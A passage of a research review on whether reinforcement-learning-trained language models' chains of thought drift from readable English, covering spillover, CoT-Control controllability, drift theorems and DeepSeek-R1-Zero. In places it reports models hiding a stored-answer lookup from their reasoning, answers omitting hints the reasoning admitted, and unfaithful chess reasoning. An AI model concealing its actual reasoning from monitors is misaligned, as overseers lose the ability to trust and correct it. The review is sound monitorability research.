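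These results are encouraging for the readability argument because they show that pressure on the answer reaches the reasoning after fairly little training. The team also says that the two word penalties were the first things it tried. If a penalty on a word can spill over into the reasoning, a general preference for plain prose might too. But the experiments only removed particular words and subjects from reasoning that was already in English. They didn't test whether rewarding clear answers would stop an odd word from spreading.

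The same results also show a problem for monitoring. If a model looks up the stored answer but has stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, the text can be legible and still leave out what a supervisor most needs to know. Developers usually train answers to be polite and inoffensive as well as clear, and there is no reason to expect only the clarity to spill over into the reasoning. Spillover can also make the wording less natural, because a model that reasons about a detector without using the word has to refer to it in some other way.

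A model's reasoning is often more candid than its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares how often the reasoning and answers of open-weight models acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the answer did not. For two of the models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was above 90%, though truncated outputs slightly raised Step-3.5-Flash's rate. Only the answer acknowledged the hint in 0.5% of cases. If spillover made reasoning more like answers in this respect, monitors would catch less. But a difference this large also means that any spillover in these models was far from complete.

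### How one network can write in two styles

Special markers open and close the reasoning and stay in the model's context. The network can therefore distinguish which of the two texts it is writing at every token, and it can learn patterns that apply to only one of them.

A toy model illustrates how this affects the argument. It represents style as a single number, with 0 for ordinary English and larger numbers for stranger writing. The answer's style is s, which stands for the habits that the two texts share. The reasoning's style is s + g, where g is the difference that the markers switch on.

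Suppose that each step of training does two things. First, the outcome-only reward happens to push the reasoning towards strangeness. The reasoning's style depends equally on s and g, so the push raises each of them by 0.01. Then training on the answer removes 10% of s. It has no effect on g, because g plays no part in the answer's style. The shared part soon settles at the value where the push and the pull balance:

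s = 0.9 · (s + 0.01), so s = 0.09

Meanwhile, g grows by 0.01 at every step and never stops.

| Assumptions | Answer's style after 1,000 steps | Reasoning's style after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the answer; g moves freely | 10 | 20 |
| Training on the answer; g fixed at 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Training on the answer; g moves freely | 0.09 | 10.09 |
| Training on the answer; g learns a tenth as fast | 0.09 | 1.09 |
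| Training on the answer; g moves freely but loses 1% at each step | 0.09 | 1.08 |

When g is fixed at 0, the argument holds fully, and training on the answer keeps both texts close to ordinary English. When g moves freely, training on the answer only halves the drift in the reasoning. It also keeps the answers clear throughout, so someone who read only the answers would not know that the reasoning had changed. In the last row, the reasoning stays close to English because something acts on g itself, as a KL penalty on the reasoning would, and not because the weights are shared.

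Assuming a steady push is pessimistic. If each push were equally likely to go in either direction, g would typically be only about 0.3 away from zero after 1,000 steps. Real writing also varies in far more than one way, and no single parameter in a network corresponds to g. The algebra can't be used to determine how easily a network learns a separate style for its reasoning, which is what matters in practice.

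The forum post *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT* proposes something similar but repeatedly warns that the idea is speculative. It suggests that the markers around the reasoning might let meanings drift only inside the reasoning, or that reinforcement learning might correct any effect on the answer without correcting the reasoning itself. Whatever the cause, the reasoning and the answer can differ greatly in style. In Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, several models often wrote illegible reasoning and then a perfectly coherent answer.

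Styles do spread from one setting to another, however. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality scored outputs higher when they contained creature words. Although OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

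In the toy model, this would be a change in s. If style is the logarithm of how often a word appears, raising s multiplies the word's frequency by the same factor in both settings and leaves the difference in style between them unchanged. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. So the same network shared a habit across two settings but still used the word far more often in one of them.

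The goblins are only indirect evidence about reasoning, because OpenAI describes the words in its models' responses and gives no separate figures for chains of thought. Shared weights also may not explain all of the spread. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and it describes a feedback loop in which models are later trained to imitate text that earlier training had altered.

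### Whether reasoning follows instructions as answers do

Asking for a particular style is a more direct way to compare the two texts. Developers put great effort into training models to follow instructions in their answers. If that training carried over fully, models should follow instructions about as well in their reasoning as in their answers.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a March 2026 test of this called CoT-Control. It combines more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score, which OpenAI calls its controllability, is the share of its chains of thought that comply. The lowest score among the 13 models tested was 0.1%, and no current frontier model scored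 above 15.4%.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, which reports on the accompanying study, gives a higher top score of 36.1%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and says that most models stayed below 10%. Both top scores could be right if OpenAI didn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about a year old, as a current frontier model. The models scored much higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instructions applied to the final output.

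The models did not simply misunderstand the instructions. GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, wrote in its reasoning that it had broken the rule, and then used the word four more times.

Part of the gap may come from length, though. Suppose a model follows a rule in 92% of its sentences, in both answers and reasoning, and one violation fails the whole text. It would pass on 66% of five-sentence answers but only 1.5% of fifty-sentence chains of thought. These pass rates are invented but close to the real ones, and OpenAI found that models controlled their reasoning less well when they thought for longer. The low scores are consistent with a separate style for reasoning, but they can't establish one without a comparison of answers and reasoning of equal length.

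The effect of reinforcement learning is more suggestive. OpenAI tracked an Olmo 3 model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics directly from the base model, and its score fell more than tenfold during training. This is what should happen if RLVR moves the reasoning away from the habits of ordinary instruction-following. But OpenAI's post reports the fall only for the reasoning. Weeks of training on mathematics could have made the model worse at following instructions in its answers too, so it isn't certain that the gap between reasoning and answers widened.

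By September 2026 the pattern had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of the company's models on CoT-Control, using only chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long to reduce the effect of length.

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three question sets that OpenAI used and for all eight kinds of instruction. Astra's score also rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning was not the cause, and it is still investigating.

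Astra's result weakens the idea that reinforcement learning always makes reasoning and answers diverge in style. Its score for following instructions in its reasoning falls within the range that earlier models reached in their answers, although the questions and lengths were not matched. If nobody rewarded Astra for following instructions in its reasoning, the ability may have carried over from its answers, as the argument from shared weights predicts. It could also have come from a more general gain in capability, and the scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

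Even if spillover was the cause, this would support the argument with two drawbacks. A model that can follow instructions about its reasoning could presumably keep it in plain English on request, but OpenAI considers controllability undesirable because a chain of thought that a model can easily reshape is less trustworthy evidence of what the model is doing. CoT-Control also measures how well models obey explicit requests, and a model could score well while its wording still drifted when nobody had made one.

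### Whether the style of reasoning leaks into answers

If shared weights carry habits from answers to reasoning, they should also carry habits the other way, and long training on reasoning might make the prose in answers stranger. Some users believe this has already happened to Claude, Anthropic's model, and call its dense style "Claudish".

In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes Claudish as very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships, full of expressions like "gated on" and "load-bearing". He found that many of the words already existed in technical fields, but he was struck by how often Claude used them and how it combined them. This is closer to the human-style shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning than to a new language. Deng built a translator for Claudish, which suggests that even prose written for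 users can be hard to follow when it uses existing words.

A blogger at slhck.info (2026) finds the compressed half-sentences more common after Claude has spent a long time reasoning or using tools, and compares this to reasoning tokens spilling into the text for the user. The blogger also finds the style very common in Claude's first response to a prompt, and suspects that reinforcement learning on code edits has taught Claude to describe changes when it should explain results.

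Even if the writer has noticed a real pattern, it isn't good evidence of a leak through shared weights. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so they can't by themselves explain why the style gets worse as a session goes on. A simpler explanation is that the model continues in the style of the text already in its context, which by then includes a lot of its own terse writing. Reasoning would still be leaking into answers, but this could also happen with two separate networks if the second could read what the first had written.

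*Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026) explains Claude's style without mentioning reasoning. cmart points out that GPT-5 writes more normally, and concludes that Claude's voice must be at least partly a deliberate choice by Anthropic. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so training on reasoning can't be enough to produce Claudish. cmart also considers whether the style built up from millions of small human preferences between sentences, but doubts it because centuries of competition among human authors never produced anything similar.

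The available measurements don't settle whether one network writing both texts keeps reasoning readable. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, reports that Claude's score for mannered prose has risen 19% since Opus 4, and that Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as human writers. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that an update to the study, which includes Opus 5.5, compares articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. The divergence between Claude's overall word choice and that of human writers fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did.

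Claude's articles have therefore become more mannered by one measure over several generations, and closer to human writing by another measure in the latest generation. Neither trend is much evidence for or against a leak from reasoning, because Graphite gave every model the same prompt and studied finished articles, whereas the complaints are mostly about coding agents at the end of long sessions. To support the idea of a leak, someone would have to show that the same expressions became common in Claude's reasoning before they did in its answers.

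## The argument that enough reinforcement learning overcomes the prior

The argument against both limits is that a long training run makes many small changes to the wording, and that a reward based only on outcomes does nothing to reverse them. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to invent a language better than English for this to happen. Length penalties also favour shorter text, hard problems require behaviour the base model lacks, and new models learn from the reasoning of old ones. This is a good explanation of how a few dozen words could drift, but the recent attempt to turn it into a mathematical law proves much less than it first appears to.

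### Small changes with nothing to reverse them

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the goal of RLVR as unaffected by how a model divides its probability among correct responses. Even when the reward favours no wording, the proportions change over a long run, because chance shifts them and the reward doesn't reverse the shifts.

Suppose that two wordings lead to right answers equally often and that the odd one makes up 0.1% of attempts. After each round of training, the model uses each wording as often as it appeared in the last 512 attempts. The odd wording's share varies randomly until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays because the model can't learn from a wording it no longer writes. Its expected share remains 0.1% throughout, so it has a 0.1% chance of taking over completely. Genes that neither help nor harm spread through a population in the same way.

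So 999 in 1,000 odd wordings disappear, but a model makes thousands of word choices. With 10,000 independent choices, each with one odd alternative that starts at 0.1%, the odd word would completely replace the usual one in about ten, typically after about 1,000 rounds. Real training would take longer because it moves the model only part of the way toward each batch's proportions. The result would be ordinary English with about ten fixed peculiarities, much closer to o3's "scoreboard" than to a private language.

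*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that the optimum under a KL penalty preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses, but that in practice models trained with RLVR write less varied text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues trained a model whose success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell. When they added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, single-attempt success stayed about the same and the share solved within 128 attempts was much lower. A penalty of that size evidently doesn't preserve the variety that the formula for the optimum predicts.

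However, training tends to concentrate on the solutions that were already most likely under the base model, according to earlier work reviewed in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, so the losses aren't random. For wording, this should usually mean that the most common English phrase replaces the odd one. The same bias would favor an odd word only after something else had made it common.

### Pressure to be brief

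A length penalty could help reinforcement learning overcome the prior, because it favors the shorter of two wordings that work equally well. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment that subtracted 0.005 from the reward for each token and used a KL coefficient β of 0.04. If a terse style is as accurate as plain English but 40 tokens shorter, its reward is 0.2 higher. At the optimum, the odds of the terse style over plain English are therefore exp(0.2/0.04), or about 148, times their value under the prior. With β at 0.001, the exponent would be 200 and the prior's preference for plain English would hardly matter.

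The experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO. These are its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is accuracy minus 0.005 for each token.

| Stage | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| After 30 steps | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| After 50 steps | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

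The model lost a third of its accuracy because shorter outputs earned more reward. This confirms that a length penalty can quickly outweigh other considerations, even with a fairly large KL penalty. The compression argument predicts that the model would learn a dense code that preserved its accuracy, but it didn't. The result doesn't rule out that longer training would produce such a code, since this run trained a one-billion-parameter model for only fifty steps, and a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy. It suggests that leaving out useful steps is easier to learn than compressing them.

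### Oddities that pass from one model to the next

The sampling argument doesn't rule out odd wording that a model inherits from its training examples. A model that would write some usage once in a million attempts will almost never learn it from its own text, but it can learn it quickly by imitation if its training examples contain that usage once a page.

A KL penalty does little about this, because the reference model changes with each generation. Suppose a word makes up one token in 100,000 in the original model's output, and each new model triples the previous model's rate. After five generations the word makes up about one token in 400. Over a 10,000-token chain of thought, the five divergences, each measured as KL(new model ‖ previous model), add up to about 16 nats. The last model's divergence from the original is about 109 nats, so the five penalties together would count only about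 a seventh of it.

Two experiments suggest how imitation and reinforcement learning could work together. Yue and colleagues compared a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the base model it came from. It solved more problems than the base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed, which was not true of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic problems with solutions that worked only forwards, only backwards, or in a mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning didn't supply the missing strategy to models that had seen only one, and accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only models and about 50% for the backward-only models. Models that had seen both did better because they learned during reinforcement learning which strategy suited which problem.

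If reinforcement learning selects wording the way it selects strategies, it can reinforce an odd style that a model inherits whenever that style helps. But a model can inherit plain English just as easily, and a developer who filters the old model's reasoning for readability before training the new one would pass on the readable part. Inheritance therefore supports the argument for drift only if nobody checks the reasoning or the oddities are too subtle to notice. Semantic drift is harder to notice than language mixing or filler words.

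### Schoen's claim about the default

Schoen states the overall conclusion most directly. He thinks semantic drift is the default unless developers act against it. He thinks compression is probable too, since nearly everyone uses some kind of length penalty, but he considers changed meanings the harder problem for a reader. His main evidence is the change he and Nitishinskaya recorded in how o3 used words like "watchers" during capabilities training. He puts less weight on the comparison with people's private notes and the speech of isolated communities, which also drift.

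He thinks countermeasures probably exist that would prevent drift with little loss of performance, but he doubts that companies will apply them with enough discipline. He is unsure whether they would make the reasoning less faithful. He distinguishes semantic drift from o3's endless repetition of filler words, which he attributes almost entirely to the model's later safety training.

nostalgebraist objects that it is unclear what could count against this view. When a model's reasoning is strange, that supports the claim, and when it is readable, the developer may have used an undisclosed countermeasure. This is a fair complaint about using released models as evidence, but the claim itself is testable. Someone would have to train a model on outcomes alone, with every stage of its training known, and track what its words refer to.

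Schoen also makes no exception for tasks that the base model could already nearly solve. Sullivan and Koller expect little drift on those tasks, so their prediction differs from Schoen's there.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller also tried to prove what each kind of training allows. In their notation, H is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and LD(π) is a model's language drift, which is KL(H ‖ π) averaged over prompts. R(π) is the model's expected reward, here its average probability of giving the right answer. They count any sequence of models π₀ to πₙ as an RLVR run if R never falls along it, and as a supervised fine-tuning run if the model never gets worse at predicting the training examples.

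| Theorem | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over all RLVR runs from a given π₀, sup LD(πₙ) = ∞ | RLVR can end any distance from human language without losing reward |
| 2 | Over all supervised fine-tuning runs from a given π₀, sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ, with γ finite | Supervised fine-tuning on fixed data can't exceed some limit |
| 3 | For every ε ≥ 0 there is a δ > ε such that the highest R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than the highest R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε | Any cap on drift lowers the best possible reward |

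Here "sup" means the least upper bound. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a hypothetical model that always writes the chain of thought a human would be least likely to write, then gives the right answer. It mixes this model with π₀ in growing proportions. Each mixture earns at least as much reward as π₀, but drift grows without limit because the probability of every other chain of thought falls toward zero.

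The proof is correct, but no training algorithm works this way. The first step of such a run can jump to text the model would never have sampled, whereas real training has to build on what the model writes. The theorem shows that the reward permits unlimited drift but does not estimate how much will occur. Sullivan and Koller themselves write that RLVR "does not in itself cause" drift. The result is also limited to outcome-only rewards. With a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, drift at the optimum can exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β.

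Theorem 2 is less reassuring than it sounds because its limit, γ, can be very large if an earlier model wrote the training examples in a strange style. The limit includes the divergence between human language and those examples, and it is finite partly because the proof assumes that the examples' distribution gives every text some probability. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

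### When perfect English counts as drift

The proof of Theorem 1 would also apply to a model that always wrote the clearest possible English solution. If people solve a problem in 1,000 equally common and equally readable ways, the model would settle on one of them, and the other 999 would share the remaining probability.

| Probability left for the other 999 solutions | KL(human ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ human) |
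|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 6.9 |

Sullivan and Koller's measure can grow without limit even when a monitor could read every word the model writes, as in the earlier example of the lost synonym. "Unbounded language drift" can therefore mean either gibberish or readable but monotonous text, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

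In practice, monotony is the more likely of the two. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) says the KL penalty that most developers use pushes a model towards one high-probability solution. In its experiments, that penalty produced a single style of solution, while penalties in the opposite direction produced several. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also attributes the loss of variety to the direction of divergence that RLVR implicitly uses, and finds that models can forget solutions the base model could provide. Reversing the direction is hard because it requires samples from the ideal distribution, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls intractable. An RLVR model would therefore probably score high on LD even if its reasoning stayed readable. This objection doesn't affect Sullivan and Koller's experiments, which measure legibility.

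### Whether better answers require stranger reasoning

Theorem 3 has the most worrying implication, that safety and performance must conflict. The result holds because people make mistakes. A model that is always right gives no probability to wrong answers that humans sometimes give, so its drift, KL(H ‖ π), is infinite, as it would be for a flawless mathematician writing textbook English.

How much drift a given improvement requires is a separate question, and Sullivan and Koller say that they haven't established how steep the trade-off is. For a single problem, the minimum is easy to work out. The cheapest way to raise accuracy is to leave the proportions among right attempts alone, leave those among wrong attempts alone too, and move probability from the wrong group to the right one. If humans are right with probability h and the model with probability a, then

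KL(human ‖ model) = h · ln(h/a) + (1 − h) · ln((1 − h)/(1 − a))

| Humans right | Model right | Least KL(human ‖ model) | Least KL(model ‖ human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 95% | All but one time in a million | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 95% | Always | Infinite | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | Always | Infinite | 6.9 |

On a problem that people almost never solve, a model could be right 90% of the time with a drift of 2.3 nats over its whole text. On the easier problem, drift would stay below one nat until the model was wrong only once in about 26 billion tries. Theorem 3 is true, but the drift it requires can be tiny at any accuracy a developer might want.

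The value of 6.9 in the last row comes from a simple policy. Let the model draw its reasoning from human reasoning, but only from cases that end in the right answer y\*. For a chain of thought z, this means

π(z, y\* | x) = H(z, y\* | x) / H(y\* | x)

The ratio of π to H is then 1/H(y\* | x) for everything the model writes, so

KL(model ‖ human) = −ln H(y\* | x)

If people reach the right answer once in 1,000 tries, keeping only their correct chains of thought gives a distribution whose KL divergence from human writing is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Over a 10,000-token chain of thought, that averages less than a thousandth of a nat per token, and each chain is still one that a person might have written. Shenfeld and colleagues' result about the nearest always-correct policy has the same form, with the base model in place of human writers.

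Sullivan and Koller concede that changes to the answers can satisfy Theorem 3 without any change to the chain of thought, but they argue that this still counts as drift. On a task that humans struggle with, they argue, human text consists mostly of wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. A model that earned more reward without changing its reasoning much would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to.

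The reply leaves out the policy just described, which writes the rare human solution more often without changing what any of the reasoning means. Wrong reasoning before a right answer could also mean that the model worked out the answer without relying on the text. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, saw something like this in a seven-billion-parameter language model that they trained to play chess. They got their strongest player by fine-tuning the model to predict the best move directly and then applying reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. That reasoning was unfaithful, but its words may have kept their ordinary meanings.

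When they instead fine-tuned on sequences of several moves, reinforcement learning gave comparable play with faithful reasoning. This is only one case, but it shows that reasoning can fit the answer without much loss of performance. Sullivan and Koller cite an opposite case from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and when the researchers added a language penalty when training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, readability improved but performance fell. The drop is consistent with Theorem 3, but almost any additional training objective can reduce accuracy somewhat. Sullivan and Koller include no experiment on this theorem but plan to add one.

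The calculation for the human-like policy also has gaps, because a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Suppose an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, one person in 10,000 solves the problem properly, and everyone else guesses. About 11 people in 10,000 get it right, ten of them by luck. A policy that keeps all the right answers would write guesswork 91% of the time, and an outcome-only reward would score the guesses and the sound solution the same. Keeping only the sound solution would move the policy 9.2 nats from the prior, which is still a small number. Even a proof with 100 steps, each of which a person would think of one time in ten, would move it only about 230 nats. The formula gives no useful estimate for problems that need ideas no human would ever write down.

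For this reason, Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, their base model's accuracy was above zero but below 5% on 25 problems, and they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. On the harder AIME24 competition, they did so for five out of six problems. Some of the model's rare correct answers therefore came from valid reasoning, but this doesn't show that most did. Trained people can also solve these problems, so these results don't test the case that Sullivan and Koller have in mind.

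It is also uncertain whether training would find the human-like policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the natural target of RLVR as the base model restricted to correct answers, but finds this target "structurally unreachable" when training minimises the usual KL divergence directly, because that divergence is infinite for any model that still makes an occasional mistake. With a KL penalty, training can aim at a nearby target instead, but in practice it tends to narrow the range of solutions. So reinforcement learning may still produce strange language, even though the human-like policy shows that high reward doesn't require it.

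### Sharpening or discovery

If strange wording comes from discovering new behaviour, as Sullivan and Koller suggest, a great deal depends on whether reinforcement learning discovers anything. Yue and colleagues gave the best-known negative answer. They compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

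pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Testing with a large k can therefore reveal abilities that a single-attempt test would miss.

The tests covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME24, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. RLVR had mostly sharpened the models' behaviour,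 making solutions that the base models could already produce more frequent.

They also measured how predictable the trained model's text was to the base model, using only two AIME24 problems and 16 responses from each model. It was as predictable as the more predictable part of the base model's own text.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar result on easier problems. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after reinforcement learning but had failed beforehand when always choosing the most likely token. With random sampling, the original model solved an average of 23.5% of them in a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught the model to format its work in ways that brought out what it could already do. Longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

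Sullivan and Koller cite *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of unusually long reinforcement learning, as evidence that language models can develop new behaviour when they train on new kinds of reasoning task. Its title says that longer training "expands reasoning boundaries". If so, Yue and colleagues may have stopped training their models too early. They leave open whether models given much more RLVR could eventually surpass the base model.

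Chess is a more controlled test because researchers can know all of a model's training data and check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning about puzzles and applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 otherwise. They averaged over 128 chains of thought per puzzle to see how a model's choice of move had changed.

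On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues call this tail discovery. In one puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%, but after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the model ranked the correct move first.

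If training had only sharpened the old probabilities, raising them all to a single power and rescaling them would reproduce the new ones. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best such power accounted for only about 17% of the change. But training also strengthened wrong moves more often on the hard puzzles. As a result, pass@16 barely rose in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, much as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

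These findings conflict less than their labels suggest, because both could correctly describe the same change. If a model initially gives the right move a 4% probability, Shen and colleagues would call it a discovery when that move later rises into the top three. By the pass@k formula, though, the model had a 48% chance of finding the move within 16 attempts and a 99.5% chance within 128, so Yue and colleagues would say the model could already find it.

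Language drift depends on how rare a behaviour can be before training stops finding it. The chess result supports the claim that training can promote unusual behaviour when it helps, but five percent is far more likely than one in a million, so the result doesn't show that a model could find a code with a million-to-one chance. It also isn't evidence about wording, because these models reason in chess moves with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Even in the 50-million-parameter model, the choice of move became much more concentrated than the reasoning. The entropy of its choice of move, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 1.370 to 0.705, while the entropy of its reasoning tokens fell only from 0.536 to 0.492.

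A task can also be so hard that a model learns very little from training. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach chess to two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and their accuracy on puzzles stopped improving early. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning made their written reasoning much more thorough but didn't raise the level at which their accuracy stalled, possibly because they knew too little chess. Hard tasks therefore don't automatically produce new behaviour. There is even less reason to assume they produce new language, because a model that learns to work backwards from a goal can describe what it is doing in plain English. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise a link between new behaviour and new wording, and the evidence for it has to come from their experiments rather than from the dispute about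 sharpening.

### How much reinforcement learning developers now use

The evidence for sharpening comes mostly from short runs, so its relevance depends partly on how much longer developers now train. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, after which the industry turned to training pretrained models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains in capability to using more computing power for reinforcement learning.

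Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, but maintains that such scaling lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of computation at the time of use. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports second-hand that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, disclosed using more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. It also reports a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base. By contrast, for the fully documented Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters, all the stages after pretraining took about nine of the 56 days of training.

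Shen and colleagues found that the best share of computing to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter chess model as the total budget grew. A curve fitted across model sizes put the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so those percentages may not carry over, but the trend is consistent with what developers appear to be doing.

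Comparisons of cost can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and at 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text. A dollar spent on reinforcement learning therefore buys fewer operations than one spent on pretraining.

More computing doesn't necessarily bring more drift, either. A developer can use ten times as much computing by letting the model write attempts ten times as long, without making any more updates to its weights. Larger batches would slow the random kind of drift. In the example with two equally good wordings, doubling the batch from 512 to 1,024 attempts doubles the computing needed for each round and also roughly doubles the number of rounds an odd word needs to take over. A length penalty, by contrast, always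 pushes in the same direction, and larger batches only make that push more consistent. The number of updates and the terms in the reward would therefore predict drift better than the total amount of computing.

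## Training experiments that measured drift

Few published experiments use a known reward and also examine the reasoning text closely. In those that do, training that rewards only outcomes has led to mixed languages, stilted English and strings of nonsense. None has yet found a private language that a model needs to reach correct answers.

### Reinforcement learning applied straight to a base model

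The classic case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward was split equally between getting a correct result and putting the reasoning and answer inside the right tags, so it didn't depend on how the model worded its reasoning.

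R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also lists R1-Zero among the models that often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words.

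DeepSeek did use a KL penalty, with β at 0.001, but every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore only discouraged divergence from a version at most 400 steps old. The run used 26 reference models in succession, and once a habit was common in a new reference model, the penalty no longer discouraged it. The limit of 1/β on total divergence doesn't apply to a run like this.

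R1-Zero's language mixing is weaker evidence against the prior than it may seem. DeepSeek attributes it to the base model's training on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. A style that the base model wrote once in a million attempts would have appeared only about five times in the run, and switching between two languages it knew well was presumably much more common. R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can leave a model with habits its developers don't want, but this habit drew on the pretraining data.

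*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) also found that the prior influences which language a model reasons in. Under RLVR, the reasoning moved towards the language that dominated pretraining as the model got better at its task. The effect was stronger with an English-centred base model, harder tasks, long chains of thought and more random sampling. It also appeared outside mathematics. Drift towards English would make the reasoning easier for an English-speaking monitor to follow, but harder for someone who had asked the question in another language.

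### The cost of keeping the reasoning in one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

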